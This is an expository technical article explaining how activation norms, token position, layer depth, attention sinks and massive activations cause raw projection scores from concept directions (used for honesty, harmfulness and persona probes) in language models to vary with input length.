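# How activation norms make raw projection scores follow input length

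## What a raw projection score measures

A projection score measures how strongly a language model's internal state points along a direction that stands for a concept, such as honesty, harmfulness or empathy. Researchers find the direction by comparing the model's internal states on two contrasting sets of texts. They then take the dot product of the direction with the model's state on a new text and treat a high value as a sign of the concept. The method takes little extra compute, since the model computes these states anyway. Researchers have used it to look for lies, flag harmful prompts and track a chatbot's persona through a conversation.

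A raw projection score is a dot product, so it grows with the size of a language model's internal state as well as with its alignment to the concept direction. These states differ in size between layers and between positions in a text, so a long text and a short one can receive different scores even if both express the concept equally.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Below, "length" means the number of tokens in a text. The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A model with 8 billion parameters typically has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 coordinates. Each layer contains an attention block, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which works on every token separately. Each block computes an output and adds it to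 the vector at each token position. This running sum is called the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one position is an activation, written h. The activation's Euclidean norm, ‖h‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates.

Most current language models are pre-norm transformers. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, write the two updates of a layer in a form that comes down to this:

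h ← h + Attention(Norm(h))

h ← h + FeedForward(Norm(h))

"Norm" in these lines is a rescaling step, usually RMSNorm or LayerNorm. RMSNorm divides the activation by the root mean square of its coordinates, which equals ‖h‖/√d for a vector with d coordinates, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates before it divides. Both rescale only the copy that enters the block, so the residual stream keeps the size that the additions have given it. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) gives this accumulation of un-normalised outputs as a reason to score prompts by angle.

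If one multiplies an activation by 1.5, the next block receives practically the same input as before, because RMSNorm divides the factor out again. The dot product of the activation with a fixed direction rises by half. A raw projection score therefore includes a quantity on which the next block's output does not depend. (The norm still has some influence on the computation, since a block's output turns a large vector less than it turns a small one.)

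### From contrast pairs to a concept direction

To find a direction for a concept, researchers usually start from contrast pairs, which are prompts meant to differ only in that concept. For honesty, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, instruct a model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person, and let the same statement follow both instructions. They subtract one activation from the other within each pair, normalise the differences and take their first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. They also test a simpler recipe, the difference between the mean activations of the two sets:

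v = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖

This mean difference did best overall in their comparison of methods for the concept of utility. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, add a correction for the scatter within each set, which improved their detection of harmful prompts by 0.5 to 0.8 points of F1, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 100.

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. The method applies the mean difference to a model's own answers, and *Persona Matters* (2026) follows the same procedure. The model answers each of 20 questions under opposed system prompts, one encouraging a trait and the other encouraging its opposite. A second model judges the answers and discards any that are incoherent or fail to show the intended trait. The persona vector is the mean activation over the tokens of the answers with the trait, minus the same mean for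 the answers with its opposite.

Dividing by ‖m₊ − m₋‖ sets the length of v to one but doesn't change the length of h, which researchers handle in different ways. Zou and colleagues score a text with the plain dot product of activation and direction. Their appendix mentions normalising the test activations, but with parameters fixed during training. Because these parameters are the same for every text, they can shift the zero point of the scale or change its units, but they don't remove the differences in norm between texts. Their lie detector sums such scores over 20 middle layers, which gives layers with larger norms more weight in the total unless the fixed scaling happens to even out the norms.

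*Neural Transparency* (2025), which builds an interface on persona vectors, also uses a raw projection. It scores a system prompt as h·b/‖b‖, where h is the activation at the prompt's final token and b is the persona vector. Dividing by ‖b‖ makes traits easier to compare but leaves ‖h‖ in the score. Mohammad and Bayazıt instead divide by both norms, which gives the cosine score, equal to the raw projection divided by ‖h‖. Llorente-Saguer converts the cosine score into an angle.

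The persona interface's developers also found a length effect. They generated system prompts of one to five sentences, each meant to express a trait as strongly as possible, and shorter prompts scored higher in magnitude for equivalent content. They suspected noise from averaging over more tokens, but that doesn't seem to fit a score taken at a single final token, which involves no averaging over the prompt. The pattern could come from a difference in norm or in alignment, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

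### Norm times cosine

The identity behind all this is short. Let θ be the angle between h and v. The law of cosines gives the squared distance between the two vectors as

‖h − v‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖v‖² − 2‖h‖‖v‖ cos θ

Multiplying out the same squared distance with dot products gives

‖h − v‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 h·v

The two right-hand sides must agree, and since ‖v‖ = 1,

h·v = ‖h‖ cos θ

An activation with norm 40 and a cosine of 0.05 with the concept direction v, an angle of about 87.1 degrees, has a raw projection score of 40 × 0.05 = 2. An activation with norm 60 at the same angle scores 3. A score of 3 could also come from an activation with norm 40 that has turned about 1.4 degrees closer to v, to a cosine of 0.075. A reader can't tell from the score alone whether the norm or the angle changed, and only the turn towards v is a change in alignment with the concept.

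The norm's effect on raw projection scores varies by model. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured norms at the last prompt token, three quarters of the way through the layers, on ten collections of text. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) averaged 8.0% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 52.7% in Gemma-2-9B-it. If the cosine stayed at 0.05 and the norm averaged 40, the score would average 2, and variation in the norm alone would give it a standard deviation of 0.16 in the Llama model and about 1.05 in the Gemma model.

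The norm itself mostly does not carry the concepts that Aparin and Gaintseva tested, so its presence in the score adds little useful information about them. They trained linear classifiers on raw activations, on activations rescaled to unit norm, and on the norm alone. For truthfulness in the Llama model, the accuracies were 81.6%, 81.1% and 53.8%, respectively. Results were similar for the other models and concepts (sentiment and toxicity), with the norm alone near chance.

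### Shared mean, position and content

By the identity, a larger norm means a larger score when the activation keeps its direction. If the activation instead grows along one particular direction, the effect on the score depends on that direction.

Song and Zhong offer a decomposition that makes this precise. They record the activations of many texts at one layer and average them in different ways. The average over all texts and all positions is the shared mean, μ. The average over all texts at position t, minus μ, is the position part, p_t. Whatever remains in a particular text at that position is the content part, c. (They split this remainder further, into an average for each text and a residual; the sum is enough here.) Every activation is then

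h = μ + p_t + c

and because the dot product distributes over addition, so is every raw projection score:

h·v = μ·v + p_t·v + c·v

The term μ·v is constant for the layer, so it cancels in any comparison between texts. The term p_t·v is the same for every text at position t. Only c·v depends on the text's content. By construction, the content part c averages to zero over the texts at each position, so the average score at position t is (μ + p_t)·v. The vector μ + p_t is the position mean, which is the average activation at that position over many unrelated texts.

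The position part is substantial in some models. Song and Zhong compare its magnitude with that of the activations after subtracting the shared mean. Averaged over layers, the ratio is 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2, about 0.3 in BLOOM and 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2, depending on the texts. But the position part affects the score only through its projection on v. Suppose that a position part at right angles to v raises the norm of the activation above from 40 to 60. The raw score stays at 2, because the cosine score falls from 0.05 to 0.033 and offsets the larger norm.

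The direction v may be orthogonal to the position part, but this is not guaranteed. If both prompts of a contrast pair have the same length and the researcher takes both activations at the same position, the subtraction cancels μ and p_t and leaves only a difference of content. Song and Zhong also find that position and context vectors are nearly orthogonal in GPT-2, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.04 to 0.05, but the figure is 0.19 to 0.32 in Llama 2. Even 0.05 is as large as the cosine that represented the whole signal in the worked example. Context vectors are also not concept directions, so a researcher would need to measure the projection of p_t on each v.

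### A shifted average or a wider spread

Suppose now that norms do grow with length while the angles stay as they were. What happens to the scores of a large group of texts depends on their average cosine with v. If every text in the group has norm r, and their cosines have mean c̄ and standard deviation s, then the scores have mean r·c̄ and standard deviation r·s. Here is what a rise in norm from 40 to 60 does when the cosines have a standard deviation of 0.02:

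| Average cosine | Scores at norm 40 (mean ± s.d.) | Scores at norm 60 (mean ± s.d.) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.0 ± 0.8 | 3.0 ± 1.2 |
| 0 | 0 ± 0.8 | 0 ± 1.2 |
| −0.05 | −2.0 ± 0.8 | −3.0 ± 1.2 |

The average moves only if the average cosine is not zero, and it moves away from zero, so larger norms can also lower a score. The spread widens in every case. (When norms vary within the group as well, the mean score also picks up the covariance of norm and cosine, which adds to the average if the texts with large norms tend to be the better aligned ones.)

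When scores spread out but their average stays the same, the change is easy to miss because the correlation between score and length stays near zero. It still changes the share of texts that a fixed threshold flags. With an average cosine of zero and normally distributed scores, a threshold of 1.6 flags about 2.3% of the texts at norm 40 and about 9.1% at norm 60.

Average cosines are likely to differ from zero. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) starts from an older finding that two random activations from the same layer tend to have a positive cosine similarity, often above 0.5, and models each activation as a large shared vector plus noise. If that is right, most activations point roughly along μ, and their average cosine with v is close to the cosine between μ and v. The subtraction that produces v does not force this cosine to be zero. For instance, if the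 activations in the positive set are 3% larger than those in the negative set, the difference of the means contains 0.03 μ, which tilts v towards μ. When the whole activation grows with position, the position part of the decomposition lies along μ, and p_t·v rises or falls as the activation grows.

Measured angles are consistent with this. Llorente-Saguer took the first principal component of a model's activations on 200 harmless prompts as a reference direction. Ordinary prompts lay on average 1.17 radians from it in one small Qwen model and 1.82 radians in another, which correspond to cosines of about 0.39 and −0.25. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so only the cosine's distance from zero is meaningful, and this direction does not come from contrast pairs. With the harm direction of Mohammad and Bayazıt, benign prompts averaged a cosine near zero, while harmful prompts reached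 0.4 or more in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Along such a direction, larger norms would widen the spread of raw scores for benign prompts and raise the average for harmful ones.

### Text length and token position

Norms and position parts describe activations at individual token positions, not the length of the text. In models that generate text, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at position 20 is the same whether the text stops there or continues for another thousand tokens. Length can therefore affect a score only through the readout, the rule that produces one number from a text's activations by selecting or combining them.

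When the readout is the last token, its position equals the length of the text. Averages and maxima over many tokens connect position and length less directly. The last token is also the most common readout in the work described above. Zou and colleagues use it by default for concepts, and *Neural Transparency*, Llorente-Saguer, and Mohammad and Bayazıt all score a prompt at its final token. Zou and colleagues also end their concept prompts with the same few words, so the last token is always the same word, but its position still increases by one for every token added to the text.

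For a last-token readout, the decomposition then reads

score = μ·v + p_n·v + c·v

with the length n in the place of the position t. Over many unrelated texts of n tokens, the average score is roughly the position mean at n projected onto v. It is only roughly so because last tokens are often full stops or template words, which are not a fair sample of the tokens found at position n in running text.

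## How norms change with layer depth and token position

Norms differ a great deal between layers, but this doesn't affect comparisons between texts scored at the same layer. Differences between token positions matter more for length effects, because the position of the last token is the length of the text. Beyond the first few tokens, these differences appear to be small.

### Growth through the layers

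In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the norm grows by about 4.5% per layer. This rate is roughly constant from layer 5 to layer 41, so the norm grows exponentially over those layers. Over all 48 layers, the same rate would multiply the norm by 1.045⁴⁸, or about 8. In many other models, the norm also grows exponentially over some layers, at a rate that differs by model. In the small GPT-2, the growth is faster than exponential, and Song and Zhong report that average norms in GPT-2 increase more than 100-fold. In a few models from the research group EleutherAI, the norm instead falls over some layers.

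Some growth follows from addition alone. Suppose that a layer adds an update u to the activation h, that the norm of u is a fraction a of ‖h‖, and that the cosine between the two is ρ. Then

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² (1 + 2aρ + a²)

An update at right angles to h (ρ = 0) still increases the norm of h. The norm shrinks only if ρ is below −a/2, which means the update points partly against h. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, argue that updates are unlikely to do this consistently in such a high-dimensional space. To increase the norm by 4.5%, an update at right angles must have about 30% of the activation's norm, while a perfectly aligned one needs only 4.5%.

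Adding updates doesn't by itself make the norm grow exponentially. If an activation starts with norm 1 and every layer adds an update of norm 1 at right angles to the current activation, the norm after ℓ layers is √(1 + ℓ). After 48 layers the norm is 7, and the last layer increases it by only 1%. For exponential growth, the updates must get larger with depth, even though the rescaling step gives every block an input of the same size.

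In GPT2-XL, the larger updates seem to come from the weights. The attention heads' output matrices grow with depth at about the same rate as the heads' outputs. When the feed-forward blocks receive random vectors of standard size instead of real inputs, their outputs still grow at the expected rate between layers 30 and 43. The random inputs are alike at every layer, so the weights must cause this growth. The evidence is incomplete, however, because random vectors activate about four times as many neurons as real inputs do and produce much larger outputs, and none of the individual feed-forward weights grows at the expected rate when measured by its norm.

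Training may produce such weights because LayerNorm makes it easier to outweigh old information than to erase it. To erase a vector v from the residual stream, a later block has to write −v at exactly the right size, but the block receives only a rescaled copy of the activation and so has no direct measure of that size. It is easier to write new information at a larger scale, and the next rescaling then shrinks everything older. With norm growth of 4.5% per layer, a vector written once falls to about 41% of its original relative size after 20 layers. This explanation remains a guess, and the models with falling norms show that some cancellation is possible.

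Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, propose instead that the growth encodes the layer's index. They examined the learned weights by which RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate in 16 pretrained models from nine families. In Llama 2 7B, the weights in front of the feed-forward blocks rise almost steadily with depth, and about 99% of the coordinates follow the same trend. The proposal is based on these weights, which set how strongly a block amplifies its input, rather than on measured activation norms. Any quantity that rises steadily with depth could serve as a layer index, whether or not the model uses it as one. Their training experiments are better evidence that a depth signal is useful. A model with an explicit depth schedule matched the loss of an ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter pre-norm model with an estimated 3.4 times less compute. The variance of its residual stream was four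 times as large, which corresponds to roughly twice the norm.

Figliolia and Millidge treat the growth as a defect, because an update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one, so later layers lose influence. Their norm-agnostic network removes the part of each layer's output that points along the current activation and rescales the rest, so that the layer mainly rotates the activation. It tracks the norm as a separate number. In an 18-layer model, this cut the norm about 120-fold compared with an ordinary transformer, and training loss was lower at all five depths tested, from 18 to 40 layers. The models were small, with 900 million parameters. Still, one design improved training with larger norms and the other with far smaller ones, so the overall scale of the residual stream seems to depend largely on architecture. Raw projection scores therefore can't be compared between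 models.

### When depth affects a comparison

If the activations at every position have grown by the same factor G by some layer, every raw score at that layer is G times as large. The order of the texts and the correlation between score and length stay the same. Any existing slope of score against length becomes G times as steep, and the scatter around it becomes G times as wide. Eightfold growth shared by all positions therefore creates no length trend at a fixed layer.

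Depth matters when a score combines several layers, as in Zou and colleagues' lie detector, which sums over 20 layers. If norms grow by 4.5% per layer and the cosines are similar across layers, the last layer contributes 2.3 times as much as the first, and the last five contribute 34% of the total instead of the 25% they would under equal weighting. A length effect confined to late layers would then affect the sum more than it would if all layers were weighted equally.

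A threshold chosen at one layer may not suit another, because the norm is about 55% larger ten layers further on. In the earlier example, a threshold of 1.6 flagged 2.3% of texts when norms were 40 and cosines averaged zero. Ten layers later, it would flag about 10%. The layer also affects how much norms vary from text to text. In the seven models that Aparin and Gaintseva measured, the coefficient of variation at the last prompt token was lowest after the final block.

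Norm growth across layers can also produce a length trend directly if the growth rate depends on position. If two tokens started with equal norms, and the norm grew 4.5% per layer at position 20 and 5% at position 200, the later token's norm would be about 15% larger after 30 layers. The first token certainly grows at a different rate from the others, since its norm jumps in the early layers and then hardly changes over the middle of the network. Finding out whether the rate also varies among ordinary tokens requires comparing their norms by position.

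### Norms along a text

There is no mechanical reason for norms to climb steadily along a text, although training could still produce such a climb. Each layer adds to the residual stream at every position, so at any given layer the activation at position 500 has received as many additions as the one at position 5. Attention does draw on more tokens at position 500, but it takes a weighted average of them, and an average doesn't grow with the number of things averaged. If the vectors are unrelated, it shrinks.

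Aparin and Gaintseva provide the most detailed measurements. Their seven models have 1 to 70 billion parameters, and their ten collections of text include web pages, news, stories, scientific papers, exam-style questions and code. Besides the last token of each prompt, they computed the coefficient of variation for all prompt tokens together and for the tokens that the model generated, at the same depth (layer 24 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B). These are the averages over the ten collections:

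| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 365.3% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 220.6% | 13.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

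The middle column looks like strong evidence that norms depend on position, and it is, but a single position can account for most of it. Take a prompt of N tokens in which every token has norm 1 except the first, which has norm R. The coefficient of variation is then

√(N − 1) · (R − 1) / (N − 1 + R)

If the first token's norm is 14 times as large as the others, and the others are all identical, the coefficient of variation is 114% for a prompt of 100 tokens and 41% for a prompt of 1,000. Aparin and Gaintseva see the same dilution when they pool positions from the start of the prompt, since the first tokens have less influence as more ordinary tokens are included. A figure such as 140% is therefore weak evidence of whether norms at position 300 differ from those at position 30.

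In the Llama and Qwen models, the first token has a distinct distribution of norms. The coefficient of variation of the norms at each position levels off after the first few tokens. In most of the instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations, the mean norm of generated tokens is nearly constant from one position to the next.

This is evidence against a steady rise in the norm during generation. The table also gives a rough upper limit on any rise. If all of the 12.5% variation among Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's generated tokens came from a linear rise, the norm would grow by about 55% from the first generated token to the last. The true rise has to be much smaller, because some of the variation must come from content and the profile is nearly flat. The evidence is weaker for prompt tokens, because the plateau there is in the spread of norms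 relative to their mean at each position, and the mean could drift while the relative spread stayed the same.

Norms at the last prompt token, where scores are usually taken, could also drift slightly with prompt length. If norms rose by 10% from the shortest to the longest prompts in a collection with evenly spread lengths, the rise would contribute less than 3 percentage points of variation. That fits within the 8.0% measured in the Llama model, but norm and length would still have a correlation of about 0.34. The correlation between score and length would be weaker, only about 0.07 with the cosines from the earlier example (mean 0.05, standard deviation 0.02), because cosine varies much more than norm. A correlation of 0.07 is hard to see in 100 texts but easy to detect in 10,000.

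For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the variation in norm at the last prompt token differed between collections, from 5.2% for biomedical questions to 13.2% for news articles. News articles may vary more in length or end on a wider variety of tokens, and the figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Each figure is also an average within one collection, so the figures can't show whether long articles have larger norms overall than short questions.

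### Gemma and the base model

Gemma-2-9B-it does not fit the pattern of the Llama and Qwen models. At the last prompt token, the variation in norm within a collection ranges from 17.5% for biomedical questions to 88.1% for scientific papers. The variation stays high across most layers and prompt positions.

Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that Gemma's architecture makes its activation norms vary so much between texts. Gemma 2 rescales both the input and the output of each block before adding the output to the residual stream. Srivastava and Kanan found that the variance of the residual stream grew even more with depth in models that do this than in ordinary pre-norm models. But growth with depth doesn't explain variation between texts, and an output that has just been set to a standard size should vary less. The explanation could still work if the learned weights applied after the rescaling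 are very uneven, because the size of the output would then depend on which coordinates are active. No one seems to have tested this. Whatever the cause, this much variation would make a modest length trend harder to detect when scoring texts with Gemma.

The other exception is the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Its norms vary about as much as the instruction-tuned version's at the last prompt token (8.8% against 8.0%), but far more across generated tokens (89.6% against 12.5%). Aparin and Gaintseva link the difference to unconstrained generation and find it mainly in the later layers. A base model often runs on past the natural end of a text, and by the formula above, a few tokens with unusually large norms could produce the 89.6% figure. This explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to check by looking at which tokens have the largest norms. Until then, it is not safe to assume that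 generated tokens have a flat norm profile in base models.

### How position enters the mean activation

Raw scores can follow input length even when norms stay level along a text, because position can change an activation's direction while barely changing its norm. Suppose an activation has norm 40 and a raw score of 2, and its position part p_t has norm 4, is orthogonal to the rest of the activation, and has a cosine of 0.1 with the concept direction v. The position part then adds 0.4 to the score, a fifth of the total, but removing it would lower the norm only to 39.8.

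In a model such as GPT-2, position gets into the activation by design, since the model adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token before the first layer. Most current models use rotary position encoding and add no such vector. To see how position enters anyway, one needs a little more detail about attention. For the token at position i, the attention block computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector for each token up to and including i, and obtains a number called a logit for each comparison. It exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum, which gives the weights

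a_ij = exp(ℓ_ij) / Z_i, where Z_i = exp(ℓ_i0) + exp(ℓ_i1) + … + exp(ℓ_ii)

Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. In their dot product, only the difference between the angles remains, so the encoding affects the logit only through the distance i − j, not through either token's absolute position.

*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) traces information about absolute position to two sources. One is the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The mask gives the softmax denominator Z_i i + 1 terms, counting positions from zero. If all logits were equal, each visible token would receive a weight of 1/5 at position 4 and 1/100 at position 99. If attention falls off with distance, Z_i approaches a limit and varies less with position. If each step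 back multiplies a term by 0.9, Z_i reaches 41% of its limit at position 4 and 93% at position 24.

The other source is the first token. It can attend only to itself, so its own embedding fully determines its activation at every layer. In models that put the same BOS token before every text, this activation never changes. Ruscio and colleagues measured a standard deviation of exactly zero across eight prompts in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. Later tokens attend to this fixed vector with a weight that depends on their position, so the amount of it that attention adds to their activations should also vary with position. Averaging over many texts doesn't remove a vector that is the same in all of them, so some of it should remain in the position mean.

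To measure how much absolute position reaches the logits, Ruscio and colleagues fit them with one free parameter for every distance i − j. They then add the absolute positions i and j to the fit and record how much more of the variance it explains. The gain is zero if only distance matters. On 64 passages from Wikipedia, each 256 tokens long, it depended on the position of the querying token as follows:

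| Position | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.254 |
| 5–11 | 0.080 | 0.070 | 0.065 |
| 12–24 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.027 |
| 25–49 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| 50–99 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| 100–199 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| 200–255 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The effect falls about ninefold within the first 25 tokens, then keeps shrinking slowly. It doesn't seem to depend on content, since the average in a small Llama model was nearly the same for random tokens (0.011 to 0.013) as for natural text (0.012).

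Removing the causal mask while the model runs reduces the gain at positions 0 to 4 by 80% in the Qwen model, 62% in the Llama model and 49% in Mistral. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the lost gain to the mask and the remaining gain to position-dependent content in the residual stream. They acknowledge that this split is approximate, because the models were trained with the mask and removing it also changes the activations. In the Llama model, replacing the BOS embedding with a random token's embedding removes 40% of the remaining gain. The sources of the other 60% are unknown.

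This evidence is indirect for projection scores. Because rotary encoding supplies only the distances between tokens, the logits' dependence on absolute position suggests that the activations used to compute them also depend on it. However, the experiment does not show how far those activations move along any concept direction. Part of the steep fall may also come from the first token's unusual role as a key, since it is one of at most five tokens that a query at positions 0 to 4 can attend to, but one of more than 200 at the end of the passage. With those reservations, the table suggests that position matters most when some of the texts are very short, so comparing a 10-token prompt with a 60-token one is riskier than comparing a 200-token prompt with a 250-token one.

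### The shape of the position part

Song and Zhong show the position part more directly with their averages. They call the set of vectors p_t the positional basis. It also exists in models without learned position vectors, such as Llama 2, which uses rotary encoding, and BLOOM, which lowers attention in proportion to distance.

The position vectors occupy only a few dimensions. Averaged over layers, the estimated number of dimensions is 11 to 12 in GPT-2, about 10 in BLOOM and about 9 in Llama 2, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates. The vectors follow a smooth curve, often a spiral, as the position increases. Song and Zhong checked the smoothness by splitting the pattern of similarities between position vectors into low and high frequencies. In GPT-2, the ten lowest frequencies accounted for more than 99% of the pattern.

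BLOOM's position vectors keep the same smooth, low-dimensional structure on sequences of random tokens. Those sequences have no typical beginning, which suggests that the averages reflect more than the titles, names and opening phrases that texts tend to start with. But the smoothness depends on what a model has learned. In a small transformer trained only on addition problems, the curve was broken and jagged.

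For a projection score, smoothness means that the offset p_t·v changes gradually with t. Texts of 40 and 45 tokens scored at their last token receive nearly the same offset, while texts of 40 and 400 tokens may receive quite different ones. Because the offset varies systematically with length, collecting more texts will not average it away. On a spiral, the offset can also rise and then fall, so length effects measured on short prompts and on long prompts could have opposite signs, even with the same model, layer and concept direction.

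## The first token, attention sinks and massive activations

Position affects activation size most at the first token of a text, whose activation is usually many times larger than those of ordinary tokens from the early layers almost to the end of the network. The first token also receives a large share of the attention from later tokens, regardless of the text's content. Xiao, Tian and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Chen and colleagues traced the large size to a few extreme values, which they called massive activations. A massive activation is one coordinate of an activation h, not the whole vector. By their criterion, its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer.

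### How the first token becomes so large

The process starts in the attention blocks. The first token can attend only to itself, so it always gives itself a weight of 1. The attention output for this token is then a fixed linear function of its rescaled activation h̃:

Attention(h̃) = W h̃

An attention block has several heads, each with its own attention weights. The matrix W combines the weights of all the heads and is the same for every text. For later tokens, the output mixes several tokens and changes with the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that W turns almost any first token towards one direction, s. A feed-forward block in an early layer responds very strongly to that direction.

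In Llama-style models, the feed-forward block applies two matrices to h̃ and passes one of the results through a nonlinear function. It then multiplies the two results coordinate by coordinate and applies a third matrix. In Llama 2 7B, the nonlinear function returns its input almost unchanged for the tokens that become large. The block's output is then close to quadratic in h̃, and in a few coordinates k a single term dominates:

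output_k ≈ λ_k (s·h̃)² = λ_k d cos²φ

Here s has unit length, φ is the angle between s and h̃, d is the number of coordinates, and λ_k is a number that depends only on the weights. The second form holds because the rescaling gives h̃ a norm of √d, if we count the learned weights of RMSNorm as part of the matrices. A cosine of 0.8 produces 64 times the output of a cosine of 0.1. The coordinates with a very large λ_k share almost the same s, so they jump together in nearly fixed proportions. For most tokens, cos φ is close to zero, so these coordinates don't jump.

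Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, located the jump in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B. Before that layer, RMSNorm amplifies the first token about as much as the others. In layer 7, RMSNorm's output is much larger for the first token than for the others, because the first token's size is concentrated in coordinates where RMSNorm has large learned weights. The feed-forward block then does most of the amplification.

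This type of feed-forward block makes the jump sudden, but massive activations can form without it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model and found massive activations even in one that consisted only of attention blocks. In that version, the values built up over several layers and reached 637, compared with 3,818 in the standard design.

The values persist in the residual stream because later blocks can only add to it, and the middle blocks' additions to these coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end of the network, one or more blocks write values of about the same size with the opposite sign. Massive activations are probably easier to erase than most other information in the residual stream, because they barely differ between texts, so the weights can supply a fixed correction. In Llama 2 7B, the two largest values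 had a standard deviation of 5.5% of their mean across 100 texts.

The layers involved differ by model. The following list, which counts layers from 1, converts the block numbers that Sun, Canziani and colleagues report:

| Model | Number of layers | Massive activations appear in | Late blocks cancel them in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | layer 2 | layer 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | layer 4 | layers 39 and 40 |
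| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | layers 4 and 5 | layers 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | layer 5 | layers 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | layer 7 | layers 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | layer 7 | layer 40 |

In Llama 3 8B, the cancellation comes only in the very last feed-forward block.

### How large the norms are

At a middle layer of Llama 2 7B, the largest coordinate is about 2,600, while the median magnitude is 0.2. The massive activations are always in coordinates 1415 and 2533 out of 4,096. The norm rises by a much smaller factor than the ratio of these two magnitudes, because the thousands of small coordinates also contribute to it. For example, if 4,096 coordinates all have magnitude 1, the norm is 64. Raising one of them to 1,000 gives a norm of about 1,002, which is about 16 times as large.

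Ruscio and colleagues measured the first token's norm in two models that put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before every text. They count layers from 0:

| Layer | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.13 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 19.9 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 593.7 | 265.0 |
| 11 | 593.3 | 265.1 |
| 15 | 594.7 | 265.1 |
| 20 | 594.6 | 268.8 |
| Last (27 or 31) | 248.0 | 325.8 |

Because the BOS token's activation never changes, these norms are the same for every text. Ruscio and colleagues report that the first token's norm is about 14 times that of ordinary tokens at the same layer. At that ratio, ordinary tokens would have norms of about 42 in the Llama model and 19 in Mistral.

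The factor of 14 can't hold at every depth, because the first token's norm is flat through the middle layers while ordinary tokens' norms tend to grow. At GPT2-XL's growth rate of 4.5% per layer, a ratio of 14 would fall to about 6 after 20 layers.

The ratio probably also differs between models. Aparin and Gaintseva measured the coefficient of variation of norms across all prompt tokens, and found 479% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 140% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the first token alone caused this variation and all other tokens had equal norms, the first token's norm would have to be about 94 times as large as theirs in Qwen and 17 times in Llama for prompts of 100 tokens, and about 180 and 47 times for prompts of 1,000. These rough figures suggest that the first token stands out more in Qwen.

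The norm doesn't always return to an ordinary level at the last layer. It falls to 248 in Llama-3.2-3B, which is still large, and rises to 326 in Mistral. The norm alone can't show whether the massive coordinates remain or other coordinates have grown.

### Does the sink follow the token or the position?

A model processing a very long text can save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens available to attention. Xiao and colleagues found that its predictions become far worse once the first tokens are dropped. In Llama-2-13B, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) reached 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens along with the recent ones lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60, so the meaning of the first tokens hardly matters.

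Xiao and colleagues conclude that models typically use several initial tokens as sinks, and they attribute this to training texts that don't start with a consistent token. Their evidence for several sinks is strongest in Llama-2-7B, where perplexity fell from 11.88 with one initial token to 9.59 with four. In Falcon-7B, MPT-7B and Pythia-12B, one token did practically as well as four.

A test of whole vocabularies also suggests that massive activations depend on a token's position. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each vocabulary item at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items produced massive activations there, but they rarely did at later positions. Most of the exceptions at the first position were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training.

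Ruscio and colleagues found that the sink also depends on the token. When they moved the BOS token to position 8, the sink moved with it. In the head with the strongest sink, position 8 received an average attention weight of 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.94 in Mistral-7B. When they instead replaced the BOS token with an uncommon word or word piece, the first position in the Llama model received less than 0.05. But the first position still received 0.59 when the BOS token was at position 8, so a token other than BOS could act as a sink there.

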